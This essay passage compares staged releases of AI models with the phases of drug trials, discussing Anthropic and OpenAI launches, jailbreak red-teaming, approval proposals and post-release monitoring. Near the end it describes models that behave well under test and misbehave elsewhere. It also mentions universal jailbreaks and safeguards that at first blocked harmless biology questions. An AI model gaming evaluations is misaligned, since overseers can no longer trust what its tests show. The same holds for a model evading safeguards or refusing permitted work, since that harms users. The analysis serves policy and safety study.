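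This was much like an early live study, but with far more users than most. It helped the developers improve the product but couldn't show whether the product improved anyone's sleep or fitness, because people who volunteer for an experimental health feature may already be trying to change their habits.

There are two good objections to testing only specific uses. The first is that the most popular products have no specific use. Someone with chest pain can describe it to a general chatbot even if the company doesn't offer the chatbot for medical advice. Under Google's framework, developers should test common forms of misuse as well as intended uses, which partly addresses this, but they still have to guess what the misuse will be.

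The other objection is that some dangers come from the base model. Anthropic launched the same model simultaneously as Fable 5 for the public and as Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 adds classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about subjects such as hacking or biology and pass them to a weaker model. A test of Fable 5 as a product would measure how well the classifiers work. But someone who stole the model could run it without them, so the company also needs to know what the model can do with no safeguards.

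Tests of a base model resemble the laboratory and animal studies that come before a drug's first human trial. They can reveal a danger or give a reason for further testing, but they can't show that a product built on the model helps anyone. The clinical phases, with their live users and comparison groups, suit the product better.

### How companies release models in steps

AI companies already release some models gradually, starting with internal use. Fable 5.2 was doing real work during what Anthropic calls prerelease testing. The company reports that the model helped its engineers carry out software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

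Developers may next release a model to selected customers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a model called Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cybersecurity defenders and providers of critical software, because it was very good at finding weaknesses that criminals could exploit. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company released a public version less than three months after considering existing safeguards insufficient. As of November, Anthropic still restricted Mythos 5.2 to organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which could apply through verification programmes, while everyone else could use Fable 5.2.

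OpenAI took a similar approach with its GPT-5.6 models in June. According to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI first gave access to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and planned a general release within weeks. It later released the models to ordinary ChatGPT accounts, but gave free users only Luna, the smallest of the three.

The government also intervened after a release. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after launching them, to comply with an order blocking their use by foreign nationals. Anthropic later restored both. A separate executive order set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before the release of the most advanced models, but officials had not finished designing the process when OpenAI began its preview.

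Some steps in a staged release have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic also introduced Fable 5 to its subscribers in stages because it expected more demand than its computers could handle. Outsiders may not be able to tell this kind of delay from one caused by a safety test.

### What must each step show before the next?

Most drugs that enter phase 2 do not advance to phase 3. A step in an AI release works like a trial phase only if a bad result could stop the release. Outsiders can check this only if the company says beforehand what would count as a bad result.

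In April Anthropic said it would release models as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. In June it announced that the safeguards were ready and published some of its evidence. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards on many different requests, and had found none. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

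If jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate and testers find none in 1,000 hours, the rule of three implies that the true rate could still be as high as about three per 1,000 hours. A thousand attackers who each spent 40 hours trying could then find as many as 120. This number is only illustrative, because real attackers may be more or less skilled than the testers and many would find the same weakness. Anthropic says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them widely. That is a sensible aim, but the company didn't say how slow or how costly would be enough, so nobody else can judge whether the safeguards passed.

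OpenAI had a clearer test because its internal rules define a "Critical" level of hacking ability. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached that level. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

The preview had no such threshold, as OpenAI's announcement didn't specify a result that would have delayed the general release. OpenAI wanted to learn whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. Trusted partners could easily show whether the safeguards got in the way of honest work. But OpenAI had chosen these partners partly because they were unlikely to misuse the model, so months without an incident among them would be weak evidence that the safeguards could limit misuse by criminals.

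A limit on how often safeguards block legitimate requests would be easy to set. Suppose OpenAI had decided beforehand to delay the release unless it could show that the rate was below 2%. If partners sent 10,000 legitimate requests and the safeguards blocked 150, the rate would be 1.5%, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3% to 1.7%. The model would pass because the whole range is below 2%. As in a cluster trial, OpenAI would need more requests if most came from a few companies doing similar work.

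Government control over who may use a model did not supply the missing standard for what tests the model has to pass. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI objected to making this process permanent, saying it would keep useful tools from people who need them. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, wants the government to set minimum safety standards for developers, require independent checks, and monitor powerful models that companies use only internally.

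### The case for approval before release

The idea of drug-style testing for AI is older than today's chatbots. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced models, cites "AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials", a 2019 *Wired* article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. In 2023 Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic, suggested an FDA-like system to Congress.

The best argument for approval is that it changes what companies find out. A company that profits from an early launch may stop testing once it is satisfied, while a regulator with a higher standard can demand more. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company has good reason to cooperate because it will need the same regulator's approval for its next product. The AI Now Institute (2024), which studies the social effects of AI, points out that much of the drug industry was opaque before the FDA existed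 and the agency's demands greatly increased what people know about how drugs work. On this view, AI lacks good tests partly because none are required.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) highlights another useful feature of the FDA's system: developers must show that a product is safe and effective at several approval points, and riskier or newer products face more tests. *Certified Safe* argues that this would suit advanced AI because companies develop models in similar stages, giving a regulator natural points to check them.

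Amodei also wants outside testing to be compulsory and the government to be able to block or reverse a release. He compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, but his main model is the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. That choice affects the design of the tests, because regulators check aircraft against technical standards rather than in randomized trials. His tests would cover four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would not measure whether a model helps its users, which is the main purpose of a phase 3 drug trial.

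Under Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), developers would publish a description of their tests with each major new model and a broader risk report at least every six months. The risk report would include any much riskier models that developers were using only internally. Independent evaluators would review the report, and a government agency could respond to serious problems with fines or a ban on further releases, depending on which of several options lawmakers chose.

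This would be a big improvement on voluntary disclosure, but its timing rules are weaker than those of a drug trial. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 came out within five months, so all three could have appeared between two risk reports. The framework doesn't clearly require evaluators to finish their review before a model goes on sale. Lawmakers will need to add that requirement if they want the review to work like a trial phase.

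Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful about approval. They argue that it works for drugs because regulators know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can measure them with large samples and established methods. Advanced AI has few equivalents to this knowledge, data and methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar gap in a proposal from OpenAI, which was much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would carry out the assessments.

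These are strong reasons against copying the FDA's rules immediately, but weaker reasons against requiring tests at all. Under the first general drug law Congress passed, in 1906, the government could only remove bad products after they went on sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof that drugs worked in 1962. Regulators and scientists developed the tests along the way. But AI Now's argument depends on laws that require more than companies already do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest US state bills on AI had failed by June 2026, while more modest ones that follow industry practice had become law.

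### The cost of waiting

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval could do more damage in AI than in medicine. A delayed drug harms people with one disease, but a delayed general-purpose model could hold back work in every field that would have used it, including medical research and cybersecurity. Large companies can pay lawyers and survive a delay, while start-ups and university laboratories often can't.

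A company can release a model for some subjects and delay its release for others while testing continues, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Anthropic did much the same when it had a weaker model answer Fable 5's riskiest requests. The safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affected biologists more because at first they diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones.

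The argument about small companies also depends on which developers the rules cover. Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. That would exempt start-ups, but a dangerous model may eventually cost much less to build. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests the rules might later need to depend on what a model can do.

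Other critics would focus most of the effort on monitoring models after release. In the Fitbit study, 13,000 users found problems that careful testers had missed. OpenAI says that no evaluation can represent every product, workflow or attack, so it reproduces and fixes newly discovered jailbreaks and adds them to its later tests. The dynamic deployment proposal described earlier would do something similar in hospitals. If a trial takes a year and a model is replaced after three months, monitoring may be the only way to collect evidence about the version people are using.

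Developers may lose interest in investigating a product's problems once it is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had agreed to do. Monitoring after release also usually lacks a comparison group, and it depends on someone noticing the harm. According to Google's framework, user complaints and reports of serious incidents probably won't be enough by themselves.

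A gradual release can solve part of this problem with little extra work. If a company plans to give a new version to half its customers this week and the rest two weeks later, it can choose the first half at random. Those two weeks then serve as a randomized trial comparing the new version with the old one. Suppose one user in 1,000 reports a serious error with the old version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.1 in 1,000, the company would need about 1.7 million people in each group. A large AI company could easily include that many, though a network of clinics could never recruit them.

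Such a trial could measure only what the company can see, such as complaints, corrections or abandoned tasks. These are closer to process outcomes than to patient outcomes. A company that wanted to know whether its chatbot's advice kept people out of hospital would have to follow up some of its users, as Penda did with its patients.

### Failures that a trial would miss

Even a large trial whose average result is excellent and accurate may not detect a rare failure. Suppose a model gives dangerously wrong advice once in every million conversations. A trial with 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of including even one case, and researchers would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance. If the model then handled 100 million conversations a day, it would give dangerously wrong advice about 100 times a day.

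Severe misuse is even harder to study this way, because the harm depends on what the most capable attackers can do, and a trial with ordinary users might include no attackers. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers access to a model and measure how far each person gets with a harmless task that resembles one step in making a weapon. This would show whether the model helps the average volunteer, but a determined expert with months to spare might get much more help from it.

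Developers try to fill the gap with red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But red teams tend to look for problems that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They also caution against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest possible rules because someone has imagined a terrible outcome, without considering how people would respond to that outcome.

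The most fundamental problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. A drug can't detect that it is in a trial, but training may teach an advanced model to behave well under test conditions and not elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of real conversations, and only a fraction *q* of test conversations are realistic enough for it to treat them as real. The chance that *n* tests reveal the problem is

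1 − (1 − *pq*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a problem appears in one in 1,000 realistic tests, 10,000 realistic tests will almost certainly reveal it. If only 1% of the 10,000 are realistic, the chance of finding it falls to about 10%. If none are realistic, running more of them won't reveal it. Developers would therefore gain more from making tests realistic than from running more of the same tests.

Staged evaluation can help here because a silent study uses real cases. A company could run a new model on copies of real requests and have reviewers check its answers before any user sees them. The model would have few clues that the requests were part of a test. A silent study would still miss a model that misbehaves only in situations that haven't arisen yet, such as when it gains access to a bank's computers. Carpenter and Ezell suggest adding methods that examine a model's internal workings, which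 might detect a dangerous tendency before it affects the model's behavior. In 2024 they considered it an open question how much these methods could reveal about large models.

They think regulators can gradually overcome many of these obstacles by learning from incidents and improving their tests, as drug regulators did. The main weakness they identify in this approach is that the worst failures could be hard to recover from. Early drug regulators could tighten the rules after a disaster and test the next drug more carefully, but tests for the most severe AI risks would have to work before the first disaster, with no earlier case to guide their design.
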